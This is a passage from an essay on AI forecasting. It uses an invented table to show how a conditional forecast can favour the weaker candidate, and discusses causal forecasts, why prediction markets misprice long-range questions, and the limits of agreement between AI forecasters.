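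A correct conditional forecast can even lead a voter to the wrong choice. In Alexander's example, Democrats are deciding whether to nominate Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. An AI might give Ocasio-Cortez a 90% chance of winning if nominated and Newsom 50%, because Democrats would nominate a socialist only in an economic crisis that had already doomed the Republicans. This table uses invented numbers to show how that could happen.

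| | Ocasio-Cortez | Newsom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis, if nominated | 96% | 10% |
| Chance of winning in a crisis | 92% | 95% |
| Chance of winning without a crisis | 35% | 45% |
| Overall chance of winning, if nominated | 90% | 50% |

Newsom is the stronger candidate with or without a crisis, yet the conditional forecast favours Ocasio-Cortez by 40 points. The party needs a causal forecast, which compares how the candidates would do in the same circumstances. Alexander suggests telling the AI to answer the causal question, and the forecasting company FutureSearch added a feature for this after seeing a draft of the essay. But no outcome can show whether a causal forecast about a single election was right. Trusting the forecast then depends on assuming that the AI's skill at questions whose answers can be checked carries over to questions whose answers can't. That assumption is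 weaker support than the track record that made forecasts attractive.

AI forecasters may also disagree with one another because a company or government biased them or because they were trained on different texts. Alexander proposes settling such disputes with prediction markets. People could follow whichever AI wins money from the others, or ignore the AIs and use the market price. Because AI labour is cheap, hundreds of AI forecasters could trade on questions that few people now bother with, which might also correct today's overcautious political prices.

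Relying on market prices could work for next year's election, but traders have little reason to correct a long-range forecast. Suppose a market puts the chance of an event by 2040 at 7%, and a trader knows that 3% is right. The trader can bet against the event by paying 93 cents for a contract that will pay 97 cents on average in 14 years. The return is about 0.3% a year, far less than a savings account would pay, so the price stays wrong unless the market pays interest on the money it holds.

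Agreement between AIs doesn't solve the problem either, because forecasters who read the same evidence can all be wrong together. Alexander asked two systems for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. FutureSearch gave 7% and Preseen gave 8.8%, both within a human superforecaster's range of 5–10%, but nobody can check these forecasts until 2040.

Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres, a cause that the AI safety movement had begun to fund heavily. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander rejected these numbers because such a treaty is unlike the questions on which these systems have proved themselves, and admitted that this was "a bad look" in an essay about other people's reluctance to trust AI forecasts. The objection is reasonable, but anyone can raise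 it against a forecast they dislike. A developer could make it harder to abuse by publishing, before anyone asks, which kinds of question a model has a record of forecasting and how far ahead.
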